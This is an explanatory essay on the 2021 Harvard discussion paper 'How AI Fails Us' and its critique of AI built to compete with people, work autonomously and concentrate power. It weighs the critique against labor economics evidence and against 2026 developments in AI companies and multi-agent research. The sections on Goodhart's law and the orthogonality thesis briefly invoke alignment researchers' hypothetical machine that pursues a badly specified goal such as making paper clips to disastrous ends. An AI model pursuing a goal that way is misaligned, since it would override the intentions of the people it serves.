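# "How AI Fails Us": the 2021 pluralist critique of AI aimed at general intelligence

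## The paper, its authors and what it calls "actually existing AI"

*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, is a discussion paper about the direction of artificial intelligence research, published at Harvard University on 1 December 2021. Its seven authors argue that the leading AI companies are wrong to pursue machines that compete with people, run without them, and leave a small group of engineers in control of a great deal of capital. They would rather see researchers and funders back a mix of technologies that help people work together, which they call digital plurality. The paper draws on existing work in economics, computer science, political theory and the history of computing, and presents no new experiment or dataset.

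"How AI Fails Us" comes from two Harvard centers, the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics and the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. The title page of the Carr Center version also lists the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative, a collaboration between the Safra Center, the think tank New America and Brown University's School of Public Health. Harvard Kennedy School's catalogue dates the paper 14 April 2022, which may explain any citation that gives the year as 2022 instead of 2021.

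The authors come from several fields. Divya Siddarth, a political economist, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist, both worked at Microsoft and at the RadicalxChange Foundation, which Weyl founded to promote new designs for markets and voting. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at MIT who studies automation and wages. Danielle Allen is a political theorist at Harvard, James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Michael Jordan is a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley with a long record in machine learning. Kate Crawford, who studies the social and material costs of AI, held posts at the University of Southern California and at Microsoft Research. In RadicalxChange's *Why I am a pluralist*, Weyl names Allen as a fellow member of the foundation's board.

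Three of the seven authors worked for Microsoft, which was funding OpenAI. They disclose this and use Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as their most extreme example of concentrated power. They thank a broader range of people for comments than one might expect from a polemic, including Allan Dafoe and Andrew Critch, who work on AI governance and AI safety, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

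"We disagree on many things," the authors write, adding that each of them favors different research programs. They share the belief that technology needs a clearly stated pluralist project. It would therefore be a mistake to credit all seven with every claim, and in places they write "many of us" rather than "we".

### Where the argument came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Alignment researchers worry that a powerful machine could pursue a badly specified goal with terrible results. Their stock example is a machine built to make paper clips that turns the whole world into them.

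Weyl had attacked alignment research two years before the Harvard paper, in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019). He defined technocracy as the view that experts with training in formal methods should handle most governance and policy, while the public judges only the final outcomes. He objected that every formal system leaves something out. Its designers tend to miss gaps that do not affect people like themselves, and the people who could point out those gaps have no way to be heard until the damage is visible.

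Weyl then applied this to AI, arguing that if a small community can never fully write down what is good, it cannot build a very powerful machine and guarantee that the machine is good. He compared the project to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public. Most supporters of democracy would reject the question and try to avoid having a dictator. By the same reasoning, Weyl wanted institutions that stop any small group of people or machines from holding outsized power, and AI systems whose goals and failures ordinary users can understand. The analogy is good if society can decline to build the dictator, but it helps much less if somebody will build one anyway, as many people in alignment expect.

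Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent blogger in the rationalist community, where much early thinking about alignment took place, replied to the essay in 2021. The LessWrong forum post *It's like poetry, they rhyme* reproduces part of the exchange. Alexander's best guess was that Weyl wanted expert planners to use very simple ideas and consult the population very carefully before acting on them. Alexander agreed that simplicity and consultation are good, other things being equal, but thought Weyl took "an extremely exaggerated straw-mannish view of these things" and used it against anyone who tries to think rigorously. Weyl agreed that a more precise distinction between technocratic and democratic design would be good, but asked whether the lack of one was a reason to ignore the difference.

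In 2020 Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* in WIRED. They opened with the common fear that China would overtake the West in AI because it can collect data freely and direct resources centrally. The essay's title treats "AI" as the name of a set of beliefs about what to build rather than a set of tools, an idea that the Harvard paper later made into a definition.

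Acemoglu came to the subject from labor economics. In 2021 he led a Boston Review forum on it in *Redesigning AI*, with Crawford among the respondents. In an extract from the lead essay, *The AI road not taken*, he argued that researchers had aimed AI mostly at automating work when they could have aimed it at creating new tasks for workers. He did not expect the market to correct this, because firms ignore benefits that go to other people and researchers tend to crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even when another would be more productive. Acemoglu's complaint about automation is separate from Weyl's complaint about rule by experts, but the Harvard paper attributes both problems to one vision of AI.

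### Three mission statements

"How AI Fails Us" calls that vision "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies fund, build and imagine it. The authors say they want to avoid attacking a straw man, so they take the definition from the stated aims of the three laboratories they regard as dominant. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, described the goal as "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." For Facebook AI Research, the paper quotes the goal of its founder, Yann LeCun: "Human-level AI."

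From these lines Siddarth and colleagues draw three commitments. Human competition means setting goals and measuring progress by whether machines match or beat people at a task. Autonomy is the aim that a machine should work without human input or oversight. Centralization is the gathering of capital and decisions in the hands of a small group that builds AI systems. The support for each commitment varies a good deal from one statement to the next:

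| Statement | Human competition | Autonomy | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit | Explicit | Absent; the authors point to a longer essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| Hassabis | Inferred from the idea of intelligence as one thing to "solve" | Inferred from the hope that it will "solve everything else" | Absent |
| LeCun | Explicit | Barely visible; the authors point to LeCun's other work | Absent |

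"How AI Fails Us" relies most heavily on inference in its reading of Hassabis. It reasons that he treats intelligence as a single problem, that people are the usual example of intelligence, and that solving intelligence must therefore at least require outperforming people. The last step is doubtful, because a scientist could hope to "solve" intelligence by explaining it, much as one might solve protein folding, without trying to outperform people. The paper concedes that Hassabis's wording is "more oblique" than the others and that DeepMind has often avoided a single-minded focus on comparison with humans.

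Centralization appears in none of the three statements. "How AI Fails Us" acknowledges this, calling it "a practical consequence of the agenda rather than an a priori goal". The paper argues that if a laboratory proves its success by building a machine that owes little to people, it will pour resources into the machine and involve as few people as possible. That may be right, but centralization is then a predicted effect, while the other two commitments are aims. A reader who accepts the definition therefore also accepts a causal claim that still needs evidence.

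The authors modeled the name "actually existing AI" on "actually existing socialism", a phrase that separates socialism as states practiced it from socialism in theory. People who use that phrase look past the ideals and ask what the system does. "How AI Fails Us", however, begins with ideals, as expressed in a mission statement. The authors acknowledge this and reply that visions of the future steer investment, so "actually envisioned" AI is part of actually existing AI. That position is reasonable, but it also lets them answer a counterexample by appealing to either what a company does or what it hopes for.

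### What the authors decline to attack

"How AI Fails Us" argues that defining AI by its techniques would be too narrow. Neural networks were not the standard method for most of AI's history, and statisticians have long used similar tools without sharing AI's goals. A list of techniques also leaves out the human labor and natural resources that AI systems need. A definition that covers all digital technology would be too broad, and the authors regard that usage as little more than marketing.

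They also decline to make AGI itself the target, because AGI describes an end state and they want to criticize what companies are doing now. Many of them also think the end state is too poorly defined for anyone to meaningfully oppose, and that campaigning against it would only make it look like a sensible goal. Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe their main target as a vision of autonomous machine intelligence that would surpass people and have the generality of human intelligence, which most readers would call AGI. The remaining difference is that they oppose the decision to spend money on pursuing such a machine, rather than the machine itself, which may never exist.

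The authors do not object to the methods themselves. They name transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and they say many such techniques have "genuine utility" when people use them to empower other people. They see danger in using them to exceed human abilities as fast as possible. Near the end, they add that they do not accuse most AI researchers of violating most of their principles most of the time. To tell whether a system belongs to actually existing AI, one therefore has to know what its makers want from it, because inspecting its code is not enough.

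### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Copilot

That test works poorly for three systems that "How AI Fails Us" discusses, all with roots in the laboratories it criticizes. The paper places AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, among projects that break with human competition, because it considers AlphaGo's intelligence unrelated to the human kind. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition. If human competition means measuring progress by whether machines beat people, AlphaGo is close to a perfect example. Google DeepMind, as the company has called itself since its merger with Google Brain, introduces AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a Go world champion and describes Go as a long-standing grand challenge for AI. It also presents AlphaStar as the first AI system to beat a top professional at the video game StarCraft II. The paper can keep its classification only by narrowing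 the term to mean imitating how people think. AlphaGo's successors do not help its case much either, since Google DeepMind presents them as "increasingly general", and the paper wants the company to stop pursuing generality.

"How AI Fails Us" presents AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a model of useful AI, and few people would disagree. But AlphaFold came from a company that wanted to solve intelligence and was backed by a very large corporation. Either the aim of solving intelligence harms a laboratory's work less than the authors suppose, or AlphaFold succeeded in spite of it. The authors do not explain how to tell which is true, and a single example cannot settle the question.

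The authors see Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as a person types, as a case of OpenAI giving up autonomy while keeping the goal of replicating a human skill. They contrast it with "the GPT-3 paradigm", meaning OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The model behind the original Copilot was a descendant of GPT-3, so the contrast can only concern how people use the model, which fits the authors' view that aims matter more than techniques. But if the model improved enough to write the whole program, Copilot would move into the category they oppose, even though only its ability had changed.

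### The same companies in 2026

Three slogans are a small sample of any field, and OpenAI has partly rewritten its own. The OpenAI Charter, still online in 2026, contains the definition of AGI that "How AI Fails Us" quotes, along with a pledge the paper does not quote, to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated the mission in April without the definition and put "Democratization" first among five principles. He promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and said that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. OpenAI (2026) restated the mission and the principles in its policy agenda that June. Euronews (2026) interpreted the new principles as a retreat from AGI as the company's central focus, though the mission sentence still mentions AGI.

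Google DeepMind has softened its language too. Its mission is now "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to its *Finding humour in AI*. The old slogan was about solving intelligence, which Hassabis told Fortune was the founders' mission in 2010. The company still describes AGI as an eventual prospect.

Meta, formerly Facebook, has raised its target from human-level AI to superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported in June of that year that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had moved the laboratory LeCun founded into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yet in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg makes a claim close to the critics' own: "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence." He also warns against hoping that a sufficiently enlightened absolute power will provide for humanity, which is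 very nearly Weyl's argument about the brilliant dictator. It is unclear how far such language guides the company. A second article in Fortune (2025), from August of that year, argued that Meta's real mission was still to improve the products that keep people engaged on its platforms, with advertising bringing in nearly all of its revenue.

Anyone who repeated the 2021 exercise on these newer texts would still find human competition, since "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both comparisons with people. Autonomy would be harder to find without going back to OpenAI's Charter, and two of the three companies now promise the opposite of centralization. The Harvard authors could fairly reply that they never based their claim about centralization on the slogans, and that Altman also defends "buying huge amounts of compute" and building data centers around the world in his principles. In that case,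 centralization has to be judged by who controls the capital and who makes the decisions, rather than by mission statements.

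## Should AI be measured by whether it can do human work?

AI researchers often judge a system by whether it can match a person at some task. Siddarth and colleagues cite two projects that track the field this way, Stanford's AI Index and one run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They see "little theoretical basis" for thinking that aiming for human parity serves humanity in the long run. Their case rests on four premises, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

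### Four premises

Siddarth and colleagues argue that judging AI by whether it matches human performance steers research toward substitutes for workers, because a machine that can do a person's task could take that person's place. But many valuable tools don't replicate a human ability. Their example is video conferencing, which helps people talk to each other.

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) explains why automation attracts so many people. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something people already do, since that proves the task is possible and useful. A manager can swap a machine into one step of a process and measure the saving without rethinking the business. The US tax code also favors automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson fears this will lead to a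 "Turing Trap", in which workers whom machines can replace lose their bargaining power and can no longer insist on a share of what the machines produce.

However, an AI system's effect on workers depends on how employers use it, which a benchmark of its abilities doesn't measure. A model that passes a bar exam could be used to help lawyers or to replace them.

"How AI Fails Us" also argues that replacing people with machines brings little benefit where people are available and already do the work well. Siddarth and colleagues accept automating tasks at which machines excel, but they object to automating everything else too, especially since the resulting unemployment would make labor, which automation is meant to save, more plentiful. They add that workers usually value their jobs above the next best option, so losing one leaves them worse off.

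Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, the worker's next best option pays $22, and a machine can do the same work for $28. If the firm switches to the machine, it saves $2 an hour but the worker loses $8, so together they are $6 worse off. If the machine cost only $5 an hour, the firm would save $25 and together they would be $17 better off. The premise is therefore a good argument against machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, but not against automation in general.

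Another complaint is that researchers who aim at existing tasks neglect new ones. Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from goods that did not yet exist. The argument works well against a machine that can do only the old jobs, but it is much weaker if AGI arrives, because a truly general machine could also take on new tasks as they appeared.

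Finally, "How AI Fails Us" argues that parity targets lock in today's idea of what is valuable. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work", but what counts as valuable changes with technology. Programming would have meant nothing to most earlier generations, and economists long ignored work in the home. OpenAI could reply that its definition isn't tied to any date. The objection is stronger against individual benchmarks, because each is a list of tasks written at a particular time.

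### Displacement and reinstatement

The premise about new tasks has the most support from economics. Technology can take over workers' tasks, which is called displacement, or create new tasks for them, which is called reinstatement. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valued tasks, of which people do 70 and machines do 30. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is 70%. If machines take over 10 of the human tasks, the labor share drops to 60%. If new human tasks then replace 10 old machine tasks, it returns to 70%. If they replace only 4, it rises to 64%.

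Workers' total pay can rise even if their share falls. In the last case, it would rise if the economy grew by more than about 9%.

"How AI Fails Us" relies on evidence from Acemoglu's work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They found that displacement and reinstatement in the United States largely balanced between 1947 and 1987, and the labor share held steady. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed, and the share fell. New work also shifted from tending to favor people with little education, whom displacement hurt most, to favoring the highly educated. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in US wage inequality while the labor share was falling.

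Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, report that labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016. Its share of national income fell less, from 58% to 52%. They also point out that rich countries have higher labor shares than poor ones despite automating more, which is hard to explain unless something offsets automation. They think the offset comes mostly from new work. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

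This evidence makes a good case that the balance between displacement and reinstatement matters, but it shows much less about AI. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that the automation in these figures predates the tools people now call AI, though they trace it to a robotics tradition that grew out of AI research in the 1980s. The figures also don't show that benchmarks of human parity caused the change, since a carmaker can buy a welding robot for reasons unrelated to matching human intelligence. Siddarth and colleagues list other causes of the decline, such as market power and weaker regulation. They say economists increasingly consider automation the most important cause, but the estimate they cite for this is by one of the paper's seven authors.

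### The "uncanny valley"

A footnote in "How AI Fails Us" suggests that the benefits of automation follow a curve like the "uncanny valley" in the design of humanlike figures. People like such figures more as they become more realistic, but suddenly find them unpleasant when they are just short of perfect. Similarly, a machine far below human level replaces hardly anyone, so improving it is harmless. Near human level it starts to replace people, and in an imperfect labor market the harm to workers can undermine the benefit, as with the $28 machine. Far above human level, according to the paper, a machine again stops being a significant substitute for labor. If so, trying to surpass people in a range of skills would concentrate research on the least productive part of the curve.

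AlphaFold seems to fit. "How AI Fails Us" praises it because computers were already better than people at the task, and because the results help medical scientists do something people need. But AlphaFold's superiority probably isn't what protected workers, since nobody made a living by working out protein shapes in their head.

Calculating machines are a better test because people once did arithmetic for a living. A footnote in "How AI Fails Us" describes how these machines replaced low-paid human "computers". Employers had already divided calculation into steps so simple that Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, marveled that the best human computers knew the least mathematics. The machines later became far better at arithmetic than any person, and human computing did not return as an occupation.

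The footnote can be right if it is about improvements rather than levels of performance. Once a machine has replaced everyone who did a task, improving it further eliminates no more jobs and can bring large benefits. But the harm happens earlier, while the machine is replacing people, and machines far above human level have usually been through that stage. The same problem affects Brynjolfsson's proposal to replace the Turing test with benchmarks that reward systems for exceeding what people can do alone. A superhuman machine can replace a worker just as well as a human-level one can. Whether people were paid for the task and what they can do next matter more than how far the machine exceeds human ability.

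### When automating one job opens another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, give another argument against the distinction between automating and augmenting. They argue that automating one person's task can augment many other people. London taxi drivers, for example, spent three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same skill. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.

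Agrawal and colleagues support this with a model adapted from one of Acemoglu's. A product requires equal amounts of two tasks, so output is the smaller of the two amounts, Y = min(y₁, y₂). Only some workers have the skill for task 1, while anyone can do task 2. Acemoglu's version has only skilled workers, and AI can lower their wages. Agrawal and colleagues add a larger group of unskilled workers.

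In an example with made-up numbers, three people have two hours each, and only one can navigate. That person spends an hour navigating and an hour driving, produces one unit and earns at most 1. The others earn 0.8 each elsewhere, so the three together earn at most 2.6. If an AI can navigate for 0.3 per unit, all three can drive for both hours, though splitting the job between person and machine wastes 30% of output. Each produces 1.4 units, pays 0.42 for the AI and keeps 0.98. The skilled worker loses 0.02, the other two gain 0.18 each, and total earnings rise to 2.94.

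This good outcome assumes that workers keep everything left after paying for the AI, but Agrawal and colleagues concede that AI's owners may have enough market power to take the gains. The outcome also assumes that the AI cannot drive. If it could, all three people might be back to earning 0.8 elsewhere.

Agrawal and colleagues also make a historical argument, which may be more damaging to "How AI Fails Us". Personal computers and the internet did things that people could not do, and the paper celebrates both as products of the cooperative tradition it proposes to revive. But they argue that these technologies mostly helped educated workers and contributed to inequality and the loss of middle-wage jobs. The technologies also spread during the same decades in which displacement exceeded reinstatement. Designing technology to augment people evidently does not guarantee that most people will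 benefit.

### Which technologies are good for workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they sort technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper instead of a manual one | Little change | Ambiguous |
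| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter that lets a technician do what once took a laboratory and a doctor | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating | Fiber optic networks that need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

Better tools are only ambiguously pro-worker because extra output can push prices down faster than it raises productivity. Leveling is also ambiguous because expertise is well paid only when it is scarce. Air traffic controllers earn about three and a half times as much as school crossing guards, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. On this view, ride-hailing apps helped passengers and new drivers but were not pro-worker, since they made the old drivers' knowledge worthless.

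Gans, one of the three economists behind the taxi example, replied in his newsletter that this definition would count against education, because teaching is expertise-leveling. When few people could read, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers. He sees a contradiction in wanting AI both to spread abilities more widely and to make them more valuable, since much of their value comes from scarcity.

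Gans is right that the label is a poor guide to what society should want. But Acemoglu and colleagues call leveling ambiguous rather than harmful, and they say technologies that fail their test may still be desirable. Applied to schooling, their scheme correctly implies that it helps people who learn to read and hurts those who were selling that skill.

One example that Acemoglu and colleagues give of pro-worker AI supports Gans's side. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers, which put couriers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech, and the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers closed. But the chatbot automated a part of the job that most couriers find easy, rather than creating a new task. This made the other skills of hearing-impaired couriers more valuable, much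 as maps did for people who could drive but not navigate.

Gans also complains that the paper never clearly identifies a market failure, meaning a reason firms left alone would choose the wrong technologies. This seems too harsh. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, because replacing them shifts money to shareholders. A firm can profit this way even if total productivity falls, as happens with the $28 machine. Acemoglu and colleagues have less support for their claim that the market as a whole neglects pro-worker AI, and they admit that no authoritative estimates exist.

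The three economists also concede that pro-worker AI is a different vision for using AI, not a fundamentally different technology. They compare an assistant that coaches custodial workers with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the technical difference is small. If so, employers' choices may matter more than the benchmarks researchers set, although the economists still blame the pursuit of AGI for drawing talent and money toward automation.

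### Jobs since ChatGPT

Employment data can show whether automating and assisting uses of AI have begun to affect workers differently. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

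The researchers then looked at how people use AI in each occupation. Their data came from the AI company Anthropic, which classifies requests to its model Claude by whether they automate a task or assist a person. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. They found no such decline with assisting use, which was associated with slightly higher growth for workers over 40.

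This is close to what "How AI Fails Us" would predict, but it is a correlation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The study also classifies how AI is used, not what its developers are aiming for, so it supports the distinction between replacing and assisting workers more than the attack on benchmarks.

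Canadian evidence that AI is to blame is even weaker. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends were due to AI or to other causes, such as trade tensions and the recovery from the pandemic. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline. The Bank of Canada did find a rising risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, and like the US researchers it attributed this to harder job searches rather than layoffs. But it dates the rise from 2019, well before ChatGPT.

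In Europe, much of the evidence concerns what firms expect. The Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais found, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, that firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) noted an apparent slowdown in youth employment but concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect.

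So far, the evidence of displacement is mostly limited to young people looking for their first jobs, and even for them the cause is uncertain. Reinstatement is harder to see because occupational statistics lag behind new work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the title "data scientist" dates from 2008, but US statistical agencies did not recognize the occupation until 2018.

### Do people and AI do better together?

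The case for complementing people assumes that a person with AI can do better than the AI alone. To test this, researchers need to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Field studies often leave out the AI alone. *The Turing Transformation* describes one such study, by Lindsey Raymond, Brynjolfsson and Danielle Li, at a call center for software support where an AI suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. New and less skilled workers became much more productive, while the best workers gained little or nothing. The study is good evidence that AI can help people, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have done as well without them.

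A chatbot cannot replace a courier because it cannot carry a meal upstairs. Brynjolfsson similarly argues that AI might read mammograms better than radiologists do, but that their job has 26 other tasks, including comforting worried patients. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. However, that study predates today's language models, and an employer who automates half the tasks in a job may still need fewer people.

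Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will more often be better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a replacement has to be nearly flawless while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. This argument is persuasive for surgery but less so for work where mistakes do little harm, and they themselves expect AI to automate many core roles in customer service and translation. An assistant's mistakes are also harmless only if the person using it can spot them, which gets harder as the machine becomes more capable than the person.

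Comparing machines with people is still useful, even if parity shouldn't be the goal. An employer deciding whether to keep a person in charge needs to know what that person still adds, and a student choosing a career needs to know which skills machines are about to match.

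## Is intelligence autonomous, and does pursuing it concentrate power?

Siddarth and colleagues think intelligence belongs to groups and cultures more than to individuals, so they expect people to keep adding something to what machines can do. They think a laboratory that aims for autonomy has misunderstood intelligence. They also argue that pursuing autonomy concentrates money and decision-making in a small group, which could be true even if they are wrong about intelligence.

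### The case against autonomy

Most definitions of intelligence refer to solving useful problems and planning to reach goals. Siddarth and colleagues argue that people owe most of this ability to one another. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for sharing and remembering what others had learned. Some psychologists argue that even private reasoning grows out of social interaction.

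A second argument is about the limits of computation. Describing a student's preferences over every possible course schedule for one semester can take more storage than all the world's computers have. A machine pursuing a much larger goal could not fully optimize it alone, so the machine would usually gain by consulting whatever other minds or machines it could reach.

Siddarth and colleagues also reject the argument, which some people draw from the Church-Turing thesis, that one general intelligence could do everything. The thesis holds, roughly, that a general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. But it ignores how long the calculation takes, and in a finite time one design can be vastly more efficient than another at a given task. This is a good reply to the claim that universal computability makes a single general intelligence the best design, but a weak argument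 against building one, since a general system can hand work to specialized tools.

### Goodhart's law and engagement

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when people optimize it hard. Siddarth and colleagues' main example is social media, where platforms tune their feeds to increase clicks and time spent, which are easy to count. These numbers correlate poorly with whether users are satisfied or intend to come back, and they don't measure the profit a company makes from a user over the years.

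Suppose people use one version of a feed for 40 minutes a day and quit after three years, while they use another for 50 minutes a day but quit after two. The second version wins any test based on daily minutes, yet the company gets a sixth less of each user's time in total.

Siddarth and colleagues use the mismatch to answer critics who blame capitalism rather than AI. They argue that companies simply maximizing profit would not choose such a poor stand-in for it, and they instead blame the habit of turning complicated questions into optimization problems.

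That seems partly right, but people chose these metrics and could have changed them. A school that teaches to the test has the same problem without any AI. Autonomy makes the problem worse because a machine can pursue a bad target further and faster before anyone intervenes. Alignment researchers agree, and the paper-clip machine is their own example. "How AI Fails Us" credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with proposing machines that stay uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people, and it regards this as a retreat from autonomy. The critics and alignment researchers therefore disagree less about Goodhart's law than the paper's tone suggests.

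### Does the orthogonality thesis fall too?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might therefore have making paper clips as its only goal. Siddarth and colleagues reject this thesis, as well as IQ and the idea that intelligence is a single general quality.

"How AI Fails Us" mostly misses Bostrom's point, which requires only that being good at achieving goals does not determine which goals one has. That could be true even if intelligence consisted of many separate skills, or belonged to groups. Armies and charities, for example, are both groups that can be very capable, but they pursue different goals.

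The paper contains the start of a better objection. If human motives and reasoning both come from social life, a machine that learns to reason socially might also pick up social motives. But that would only make some goals more likely, and Bostrom's thesis is about which goals are possible. It is also odd for pluralists to want the thesis to be false, because the public would have less need for a say in what powerful machines do if intelligence reliably brought good goals with it.

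### A society without people

Even if intelligence is social, the participants may not have to be human. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) starts from a theory of reasoning similar to the 2021 paper's but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI may be able to simulate collective reasoning if reasoning does not depend on biology.

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since helped produce some of the evidence. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. They then used another AI to identify signs of conversation in the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to include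 shifts in perspective, even after the researchers adjusted for text length.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this helps in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

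They also trained a small model by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Its outputs began to include self-questioning and contrasts between opposing ideas, though neither was rewarded. In another experiment, they first had some models learn from solutions written as dialogues and others from monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue version of one model reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. In a second model, the gap had grown by step 150, with the dialogue version at 40% and the monologue version at 18%.

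These experiments show that some feature associated with conversation improves reasoning, at least in small models on simple tasks. It is less clear that this feature is social. People working alone also say "oh" when they notice a mistake, and strengthening the surprise pattern made the model check its answers more often. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining it.

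Either way, no person took part. If this counts as social intelligence, a machine can develop it without people, so intelligence can be social and still be autonomous. The best reply is that language models learn from text that people wrote, so their intelligence still comes from human society. That is true, but a system that learned from people can still work without them, just as a student who learned everything from others can work alone.

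In a *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the experiments to argue that very powerful AI will look more like a city than a single giant mind. They want to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. "Crucially, humans remain in the loop," they write, because no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good political reason to include people, but it does not show that the system would be less intelligent without them.

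AI laboratories can accept most of this view and still aim for superintelligence. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to it.

### What people contributed to the 2026 proofs

In September 2026 OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. The proof shows that speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, more than 500 a minute, which is far too many for a person to follow.

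OpenAI's staff still made some important decisions. They chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They then used another AI tool to combine the most useful ideas and pass them on. The winning group had received this kind of guidance.

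According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof also relied heavily on an unusual method for making such equations break down, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two people outside the company. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. This fits another complaint in the 2021 paper, that talk of autonomous machines hides the people whose work makes those machines possible.

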